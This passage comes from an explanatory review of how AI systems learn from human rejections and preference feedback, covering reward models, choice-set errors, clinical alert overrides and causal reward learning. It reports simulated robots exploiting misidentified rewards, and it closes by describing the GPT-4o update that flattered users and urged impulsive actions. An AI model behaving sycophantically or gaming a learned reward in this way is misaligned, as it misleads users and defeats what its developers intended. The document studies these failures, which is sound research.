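An r² of 1 means that the output explains all the variation in scores, and a lower value means that hidden context matters more. The test used chatbot comparisons in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The bell-curve version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. Its r² fell to 0.53 on the two combined, even though the model wasn't given the instruction each judge had followed.

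A developer can make a system more cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 13.4% for the cautious version with fixed scores. That version was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%).

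A wide range of predicted judgments shows that something hidden affects them, but not what it is. If the model predicts a wide range for the date-library change, half of all maintainers may firmly want the change and half firmly oppose it, in which case the agent should find out which kind it is working for. Or every maintainer may be undecided and answer almost at random, in which case knowing which maintainer it is working for would help little. Different instructions or missing facts could also produce a wide range.

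Even detecting disagreement is difficult on real data. Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also training on ties and on how strong each preference was. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, their versions would identify the divided one about 58% to 65% of the time. This could help a developer choose which examples to review, but it's too unreliable to explain a single rejection.

### Keeping several reward functions

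Separate ranges for each output also don't show which users liked which outputs. Suppose an agent makes two changes, and each pleases half of its users and annoys the other half. The predicted ranges would be identical whether the agent annoyed the same users twice or every user once.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, keep a set of complete reward functions or policies instead, and aim to include one that suits each group. They don't need to know who belongs to which group. Their method works as follows:

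1. Create many random candidates.
2. Put the recorded judgments in random order. Keep the candidates that agree with the first judgment, then those that also agree with the next, and continue until one is left. Skip any judgment that none of the remaining candidates agrees with.
3. Repeat this with new random orders to choose a new set of candidates, make small random changes to them, and start again from step 2.

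A minority's judgments sometimes come early in the order, which lets candidates that suit the minority survive. The method favours Pareto-optimal candidates, meaning that no other candidate agrees with all the same judgments and at least one more. A developer can later use a few judgments from a new user to pick the candidate that suits that user best.

On the same test, this method scored the harmful answer higher for 17.6% of the prompts, or 15.0% with extra caution. That is better than a standard reward model and similar to the best distributional one. The robot and navigation experiments used simulated groups. For example, one group wanted a robot arm to move safely and another wanted it to move fast.

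Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, but their proof assumes that nobody's judgments contain noise. This is a serious limitation, because a careless click can come first in the random order as easily as a considered opinion. The method would then keep a candidate that agrees with the click, as if it represented another group's values.

### Judgments that express no preference

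Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check whether people have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
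- A measurement artifact results from a problem with the task, such as a judge who didn't read the answer properly.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values or likes, and should be fairly stable.

A developer can test whether a person's judgments are consistent by asking the same question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing the person's answers to related questions. These tests don't detect when people interpret the criterion differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

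In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

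These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent judgments. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine having a preference about the exchange. They also describe PRISM scores as covering whole conversations, so a low score for a polite "You're welcome" might reflect bad advice earlier.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. A person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

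People are also often inconsistent when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a study in which people were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

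Inconsistency of this size can produce a lot of disagreement without any difference in values. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer but reports that preference correctly only 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, each person would repeat their choice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in the retest. Two people would disagree 32% of the time, and four judges would not all agree on 59% of pairs.

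The 68% would also occur if people had a fixed preference in 36% of cases and chose at random in the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't tell these explanations apart, because both predict three identical choices in 52% of cases. A low retest score therefore shows that a single judgment is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the person has no preference.

### Could filtering silence minorities?

If some judgments express no preference, developers may want to remove the raters whose judgments are most inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

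It's unclear what the 18.6% figure measures. In the appendix, the researchers draw groups of five raters and count a request as harmful if most of the group rate it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, using the more consistent half changed 11.3% of verdicts, and 18.6% roughly matches the two counts added together. Otherwise, the 18.6% may refer to a smaller set of requests.

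The filter measures consistency without a retest. It divides how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, by how much they vary across random sets of requests. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request about self-harm, while another gives 10 to questions about warning signs and 90 to requests for methods. The filter would rate the second person as less consistent, even if she applies a clear rule and would give the same ratings next week.

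The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing them makes the combined verdict stricter, whether they were careless or more permissive about what a chatbot should answer. Some of the permissiveness probably reflects values or experience. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower harm ratings, and that people who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ones. But these and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

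Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. This is some evidence that their filter wouldn't remove a particular demographic group. But a minority can also be people who share an opinion, and the filter clearly removes more people on the permissive side.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested the danger more directly. They applied three common methods of finding unreliable judges to two datasets whose creators had identified spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. The methods often removed honest people who disagreed with the others. Removing fewer than 5% of judges worked best, although spammers made up 15% of one dataset and 19% of the other. Removing more moved the average answer away from the honest participants' average.

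Most of the spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A retest for consistency would therefore miss some of them. But the methods that Fleisig and colleagues tested rely heavily on comparing different people's answers, while a retest compares each person's answers only with their own. It should not flag someone who consistently holds an unpopular view, so the 5% limit may not apply to it.

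Another approach is to estimate the right answer separately for each group. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) recovered the answers of both a majority and a minority with a quarter as much data, and could usually distinguish real disagreement from spam. It has trouble when too few members of the minority judge an item, which is likely when each item has few judges. If a minority makes up 10% of judges and five people judge each item, 59% of items will have no judge from the minority and 33% will have only one.

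Filtering could therefore silence minorities, though these studies don't show how often it does. Asking people to rate some items again is safer than measuring how much their ratings vary. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers can then give less weight to answers that people don't repeat, and check which opinions become rarer as a result.

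An agent can apply a similar test to the maintainer by looking at her past decisions. If for months she has rejected sound changes that add dependencies, while an equally informed colleague merges them, their values probably differ. The agent should then store her preference for the projects she runs and leave the shared weights unchanged. If she merges about half of such changes, with no pattern the agent can find, the agent has little basis for storing a preference.

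## Human constraints: when the person could not accept the output

A long record of consistent rejections can mislead the agent about what the maintainer values. Suppose her employer requires a legal review of every new dependency, and she cannot waive it. Month after month, she will close sound changes that add dependencies, just as someone who disliked dependencies would. But she would merge them if the employer dropped the rule, so the cause of her rejections is a human constraint.

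Constraints limit people in different ways, and the remedies differ too:

- **What the person may do.** A maintainer may lack the authority to merge during a release freeze. The agent can wait, or send the proposal to someone who has the authority.
- **What the person has the time or means to do.** She may have ten minutes for forty pull requests, or no machine that can run the tests. A smaller change, or one that arrives with test results, might get through.
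- **What the person noticed they could do.** She may not realise that she can postpone the proposal. The agent only has to point this out.

### Reading a forced choice as a preference

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about a person's choice set, meaning the options the person had or noticed. In the paper's example, a robot watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, plain packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes she compared the two and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

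The robot uses Bayesian inference with the standard choice formula, which compares the chosen option with all the others. So if the robot includes a packet the shopper never saw among the options, it treats her as having turned that packet down.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking the shopper is equally likely to prefer the plain packet or the flashy one, in either case by two units of value. (These numbers are invented, and β, the reliability of her choices, is 1.) A shopper who saw both packets would buy the flashy one 12% of the time if she preferred plain and 88% of the time if she preferred flashy. So if the robot assumes she saw both, seeing her buy the flashy packet once makes it 88% sure that she prefers flashy packets. But if she saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it whichever she preferred, and the robot should have stayed at 50%.

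More purchases make the error worse. If she buys the flashy packet three times, the robot becomes 99.8% sure. A more careful robot could allow a 50% chance that she never notices the plain packet. It would be 63% sure after one purchase and still 63% after three, because buying the flashy packet repeatedly also suggests that she doesn't see the plain one.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the assumed options differ from the real ones, and by whether the best option was actually available to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed options, since the robot can then detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

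The researchers tested each kind of mistake in 24 simulated cases. A person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred what the person cared about. The researchers measured regret, which here means how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options.

| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed options | Average regret |
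|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

When the person had the best option, the mistakes did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove why for the first two rows. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. If the robot loses something by assuming the smaller set when the larger one is real, it gains exactly as much from the opposite mistake. The average regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. A single mistake can still do damage. Assuming too few options also tended to make the robot overconfident.

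The mistake in the last row is the dangerous one because, although its median regret was zero like that of every other kind, a few cases were disastrous, with regret as high as 24.7. In these cases the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot had assumed, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. In one example, the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the least bad. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, and inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

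Adding a third packet to the peanut example shows how this happens. Suppose the shopper sees the flashy packet and a torn, half-empty one but not the plain one, and sensibly buys the flashy one. To a bargain hunter, the plain packet is worth 2, the flashy one 0 and the torn one −2. To the reverse shopper, they are worth −2, 0 and 2.

| Options the robot assumes | Robot's belief that she is a bargain hunter |
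|---|---|
| Flashy and torn (the real options) | 88% |
| Flashy, torn and plain | 50% |
| Flashy and plain | 12% |

The robot learns the truth when it assumes the options the person actually had. If it assumes one extra option, it learns nothing, and if it also leaves out the torn packet, it infers the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst case less likely. This is sensible if the designer might otherwise leave out options the person had, but it doesn't help when the extra option causes the error, such as "merge" during a release freeze. They also suggest that a robot could check the choice set with the person when a choice looks unrealistic, which seems more useful here. Their experiments used small grids, mostly with randomly chosen options, so the figures show which mistakes are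 worse but not how often people face each one.

### The cost of stepping in

A person watching a robot can usually stop it, but doing so takes effort. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) proposes a model of when people take over. In its example, a kitchen robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because glass could break. They have to decide before they see what the robot does next, so their decision also depends on what they expect it to do.

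For a given action that the person would take instead, the model is

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − value expected from the robot − c)

Here c is the cost of taking over, and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(2) is about 98% and Φ(−2) is about 2%. The full model averages over the actions the person might take.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the person thinks taking over would be worth 3 units for the glass jar and 1 for the plastic one.

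| | Easy to take over (c = 1) | Hard to take over (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | 98% | 50% |
| Plastic jar | 50% | 2% |

If taking over is easy and the person does nothing as the robot nears the glass jar, they almost certainly saw no danger, but if it is hard, they may have seen the danger and still done nothing. What their inaction shows also depends on their expectations. Someone who wrongly trusts the robot to steer round the jar might think taking over is worth only half a unit, and would then take over only 31% of the time even when doing so is easy.

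The robot learns its own policy and a model of the person's expectations together, from both the moments when the person took over and the moments when they didn't. On a real robot arm fitting a block through a tight hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the comparison methods improved little. In a study with ten people, the method also predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network.

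The main weakness for diagnosing rejections is that the researchers set c by hand for each task, so the model can't account for one person being tired or another finding the controls awkward. The model also assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate, and it uses only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

### Takeovers and stalled progress

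People do seem to wait. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. For each task, they trained a separate, highly successful policy and used it to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was and how close the robot was to finishing.

Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had levelled off or reversed. The researchers built a simple model in which a takeover becomes likely when progress over the last several steps falls below a threshold, and tested it on data they had not used to fit it.

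| Model | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| One bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stalled progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. The comparison counts against the idea that people react to single actions, but it left out MILE's cost and expectations, so it doesn't show how much the cost of stepping in matters. The participants had been trained on when to intervene, and if that training mentioned slow progress, it would explain part of the result.

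People often controlled the robot poorly after taking over. 30% of their interventions left the robot further from its goal, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. They used a hand controller that could move the arm in three directions and open or close the gripper, which may have kept them from showing what they wanted. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try, while task success determines what the robot finally learns.

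Drivers sometimes take over because they have to, whatever they think of the system. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision. They kept 6,206 for their analysis of driver behaviour. The rest included turns, lane changes and stops at red lights that the system couldn't make, along with scenes that the reviewers found unclear. A driver who brakes for a red light because the car won't has no acceptable alternative, but may have been happy with the car's driving until then.

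In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) separate mandatory takeovers, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones, and propose learning only from the voluntary ones. Their system adjusts the car's speed at the places where the driver intervened. It allows for slow reactions by starting each change earlier than the driver did, and for overreactions by averaging the driver's speed with its own. In a simulator study with 43 people, drivers were significantly more satisfied with this system and intervened less. But the simulated route had no situations that required a takeover, so the study didn't test whether the system can tell the two kinds apart.

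### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have unusually good records of rejections made under time pressure. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It recommended starting a drug or raising its dose, and appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's record. The doctor couldn't continue without accepting it, postponing it or giving a reason for overriding it. The alert follows fixed rules based on medical guidelines and doesn't learn from these responses, but a system that did learn would have to interpret responses like these.

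The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and chose "remind me next visit" another 182 times (14.6%). They gave these reasons for overriding it:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review the chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |

In the first three reasons, which account for 88% of the overrides, doctors said they weren't ready to decide. Only "will order a different dose" is an objection to the recommendation itself.

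This overstates how much the doctors agreed, because the list they chose from had no option for "this advice is wrong". A doctor who thought so had to pick "other" or something less accurate. Some of the 98 typed comments objected to the advice. One doctor noted that the patient had reacted to the drug with dangerous swelling, and another that the patient didn't have kidney disease. Others complained about the timing, including one who wrote "Never met him yet". Repeating the measurement might also show that the patient's blood pressure was normal, in which case the alert was missing information.

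Many doctors did follow the advice, though often outside the alert. The study was part of a randomised trial, in which doctors placed matching orders in 49.9% of cases when they could see the alert and 34.6% when they couldn't. A system that treated the 742 overrides as evidence against the drug would have learned to withhold advice that was changing what doctors ordered.

Override rates can also reflect how a hospital works. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. Staff overrode eight of the most common alerts 86% to 99% of the time. A panel of clinicians and technical staff attributed three of the eight to poor design, four to regulatory requirements and one to overlapping work. One alert prompted nurses to complete blood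 transfusion records they couldn't finish during the visit. Another often prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished checking them.

People may override an alert more often even when the alert itself hasn't changed. At one hospital, staff began overriding a warning about infection precautions much more often in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking. The investigators found no fault in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, and concluded that the masking change was one of several causes.

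Oke (2026), in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, says that a clinician's disagreement with an AI system "needs adjudication, not automatic retraining labels". Someone should first work out whether the system lacked context, whether it used an unsuitable threshold, or whether the clinician reasonably disagreed. Oke also warns against counting a missing response as a rejection. The article proposes a design without testing it, but the blood-pressure alert supports the recommendation. Hospitals may not have time to review every override, so they might begin with recommendations that clinicians override often and that could do serious harm if the system drew the wrong conclusion from the overrides.

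### When the person lacks the skill

A clinician may also agree with a recommendation but not feel able to carry it out. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nurse practitioner who knows that guidelines recommend a certain heart-failure drug but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If 35 of 50 clinicians do this, a system that counts votes will stop recommending the drug, even though the recommendation was right. The paper calls this suppression bias.

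They propose estimating each clinician's skill in each area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving more weight to the choices of skilled clinicians:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × skill

How well this works depends on the constants β₀ and β₁. Suppose the 35 clinicians who override have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9, and β₁ is 1. If β₀ is 0.1, the overrides have a total weight of 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the system keeps the recommendation. If β₀ is 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, so the system still drops the recommendation.

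The method also risks treating disagreement as lack of skill, because it estimates skill partly from how well the reward model predicts a clinician's choices. A clinician who is right when the model is wrong can therefore look unskilled. Singh and colleagues propose checking the results against patients' later outcomes, but warn that sicker patients may receive different treatment. They work for a company that sells such systems and haven't yet published any test of the method.

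If this explanation for the rejection is right, the AI should keep its recommendation and help the clinician carry it out, for example with a dosing schedule and a list of safety checks. Similarly, a maintainer might close a good code change because she doesn't know how to undo it if something breaks. The agent could resubmit the same change with instructions for reversing it.

### Standing rules and passing limits

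A constraint can be a good reason to change when the agent offers an output, or to whom, even though it doesn't make the output worse. If a clinic requires a cardiologist to approve certain heart drugs, Singh and colleagues add this rule to the reward model's inputs, so the system can account for it at that clinic and still recommend the drugs freely elsewhere. If a clinician overrides a recommendation because there is no time to discuss the drug today, but plans to discuss it next week, the researchers leave the override out of the preference data.

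A system should learn a standing rule as a condition, but it shouldn't learn anything from a temporary limit. If a project requires contributors to sign a licence agreement, the agent should remember to find a person who can sign before it submits anything there. If the maintainer closed a proposal because she was ill that week, the agent can try again when she is back.

A release freeze is temporary, but the rule against large changes applies during every freeze. The agent should store that rule along with the sign that a freeze is in force, such as a freeze notice, and leave its opinion of the library swap unchanged. If the agent can't recognise a freeze, storing the rule won't help, and it will have to ask whether one is in force.

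Lack of time can also be temporary or lasting. One busy afternoon is weak evidence about the next proposal, but a maintainer who is always overloaded may need fewer and smaller pull requests. Likewise, if staff override an alert 99% of the time for six months, the hospital should probably show it at a different time or to different people. Standing rules can also change, as the masking policy did, so the system needs to check periodically that they still apply.

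An agent that can't tell a standing limit from a passing one can make two mistakes with different consequences. If it treats a standing rule as passing, it will repeat an unwelcome proposal and the maintainer will reject it again, which is a nuisance but gives the agent another chance to learn. If it treats a passing limit as standing, it stops making the proposal, so nobody can accept it and the mistake can last indefinitely. Singh and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, and recommend tracking what a system has stopped recommending and occasionally testing those recommendations again. For the library swap, the agent could let its note expire after the next release and then propose the change again.

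## Reward misattribution: learning the wrong lesson from a rejection

Reward misattribution occurs when an agent draws a false lesson from a real rejection. For example, if a human rejects a library swap because of a release freeze, the agent might record that the human dislikes library swaps. An agent can misattribute a rejection to a feature of the output, a step in its work, or a component of the system.

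Training can attribute a rejection to the wrong feature of the output. Suppose in every comparison a reward model is trained on, the rejected change both adds a dependency and alters more than twenty files. To fit people's choices, the model has to subtract 2 points in total. It could subtract 2 for the dependency, 2 for the size, or 1 for each. All three fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which one is right. They produce different scores only for kinds of changes that the data don't contain, such as a large change with no new dependency.

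Training can also penalize the wrong step in a long task. The agent may have read the project's files, timed the old library, chosen a new one, written the code and run the tests before the maintainer closed its pull request. If the maintainer closed it because of the leap-year bug, the fault lay in the code and perhaps the testing, but a single penalty for the whole session makes all five steps less likely. Averaging over many sessions protects a step that also occurs in successful ones, such as reading the files. It gives less protection to a sound step that the agent takes mainly in difficult sessions, such as timing the old library.

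Finally, a developer can change the wrong component of the system. If the reward model gave the buggy code a high score, the reward model needs correcting. If it gave the code a low score, it had already picked up the fault, and the policy needs more training. Neither change helps if the agent followed an outdated note in its memory. (Written objections can go wrong too, if a system applies them too broadly or blames the wrong words.)

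### Matching the change to the cause

The table shows which change suits each cause, and what a mismatched change would do in the date-library example.

| Cause | Suitable change | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Model error: the code mishandles 29 February | Train the policy, or correct the reward model if it scored the bug highly | The agent stores "dislikes new libraries" for this maintainer, and writes the same bug elsewhere |
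| Missing context: the project supports an old runtime | Add the fact to the agent's inputs or the project's memory | Training makes the agent avoid the fast library in projects where it would work, and the agent still doesn't know about the runtime |
| Differing values: she wants few dependencies | Store a setting for that user or group | Training the shared reward model gives slower code to maintainers who want speed |
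| Human constraint: a release freeze | Add a condition on when to propose, or change nothing | The agent stores the closure as a preference and never offers the swap again |
| Mistaken rejection: she thinks the library is slow | Show her the speed test and leave the model alone | Training teaches the agent to avoid a correct change |

Some reactions are too unclear to match to a cause. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small language model that learns from its users, recommends ignoring these reactions instead of guessing what they mean. It also recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

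If a developer has to act on a guess about why a human rejected an output, writing the guess in a note is usually safer than training on it. Someone can delete a wrong note, but a wrong change to the weights is hard to trace back to the rejection that caused it.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

A reward model can predict people's choices very well and still reward the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

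Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label which of two attempts was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 labelled pairs, trained a robot to maximise the learned reward, and measured how often the robot succeeded. For comparison, they trained another robot on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
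|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots failed even though they were good at maximising the learned reward. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 on it but −27 on the true reward. The better robot scored only 124 on the learned reward but 129 on the true reward.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In most training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so a smaller gap between spoon and mouth meant a better attempt. The reward model treated the gap as a number that becomes negative behind the head, so it gave those positions an even higher score.

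The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher rewards. The spinning arm moved its joints far faster than in any of those data, so the small correlation produced a large score.

Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time to see what makes the problem worse:

- Irrelevant features did harm in the reaching task. The true reward ignores joint angles and speeds, and the more of these features the researchers removed from the reward model's input, the better the arm did. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the gap between spoon and mouth is relevant and the model had used it wrongly.
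- Noisy judgments also did harm. The researchers simulated judges who erred on close calls, gave less weight to the early part of an attempt, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward model's accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply.
- Hiding a relevant fact did the most obvious damage. When the reward model couldn't see what happened to the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food.

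The last result resembles the case of the undocumented runtime. The robot could do the task without the missing fact, but the reward model needed that fact to learn what people wanted. Without it, the model gave too much weight to the features it had.

The noise results are a reason for caution about learning from clicks. In one experiment, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more data with the same error rate seemed to make the robot worse. A user who doesn't bother to rate a very bad answer is also like the judge who skips hopeless pairs. The reward model then gets little information about the worst outputs, where correct scores matter most when training produces something unusual.

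Some obvious remedies failed. For the scratching task, the researchers tried more data, a larger reward model, perfect judgments and full information, but the robot still couldn't scratch. It improved greatly once they gave the reward model a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened. Penalising robots for straying from the training data made performance worse. When the researchers collected new comparisons from the robot as it learned, over 50 rounds, it still performed poorly.

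The experiments used small neural networks and simulated judges, so we can infer little about a modern chatbot from the success rates. The failure also isn't inevitable, since in a simple running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right once there was enough data. But the experiments show that accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model has learned the right reason.

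### Separating the reason from its companions

Choosing better comparisons can reduce this confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid tasks with misleading features. In some of them, an agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every good attempt ends with the agent standing still at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward keeping the water calm.

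Their method repeatedly picks the attempt whose ranking would give the reward model the most information, then has a person place it in an ordered list. Each placement implies a comparison with every other attempt on the list. Placing 20 attempts by repeatedly halving the list takes at most 69 questions and yields up to 190 comparisons. Some of these are likely to include an agent that stopped in the wrong place, where the water is calm but the task isn't done.

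In a task with lava to avoid, the average score rose from 8.7 with standard training to 17.7, mainly because fewer of the five runs learned the wrong goal. The evidence is modest because the p-values were around 0.1 or lower and no method did well at finding the right door. The method may also be sensitive to noise, since one wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place and create many wrong comparisons.

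More recent methods try to build causal reward models, which should respond only to the features that caused a preference. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this by adding artificial examples to the training data:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse and changes as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
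3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is relevant now, so the reward model learns not to favour one for its length or style.

This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which superficial features could mislead the reward model. But the language model selects the qualities that count, and they may not be the ones that mattered to the person who rejected the answer.

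*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, only one of which determines the score. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training removes the information that makes those estimates accurate.

To test the method, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it equally often to both kinds of answer. The added phrases lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and the new method's by 1.7 points.

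This is a large improvement, but it's not obvious why the method works, because the added phrase predicts preferences in the training data and nothing in the labels marks it as irrelevant. The method also limits how much information the scoring part can hold, which may be enough to remove some weak clues. It probably couldn't remove a misleading feature that predicted every label perfectly.

A stated reason can supply the information that such labels lack. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the large box is always red in training, a standard reward model may learn to reward red. The paper's method turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the reward model's internal space. Training then pushes the model to explain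 the preference by differences along that direction and discourages it from using anything else.

The researchers trained reward models on images of four tasks and then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a standard model chose correctly in 53% of pairs, and a model trained with the new method did so in 96%. A standard model trained only on the picking task scored 17%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to choose by colour. The standard model trained on all four tasks did better partly because its data was more varied, with the larger cube red in some tasks and blue in others.

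In a version without images, the new method still reached 78% on the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. However, a program wrote those reasons and they were always true, while a maintainer might give a polite reason instead of the real one.

The way developers collect data can also mislead a reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the person who writes a request often also judges the answers. If experts ask most of the technical questions and like short answers, a reward model may learn that technical questions should get short answers. Beginners who ask them will then get answers that are too brief.

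All these methods deal with rejections attributed to the wrong feature of an output, but none checks whether the output caused the rejection. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, assume that the true reward depends only on the question and certain qualities of the answer. A release freeze is neither of these, so their reward model would still have to attribute the rejection to something in the code.

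### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's account of 2 May presents several points as established:

- The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.
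- The update combined the new click reward with other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data.
- Tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

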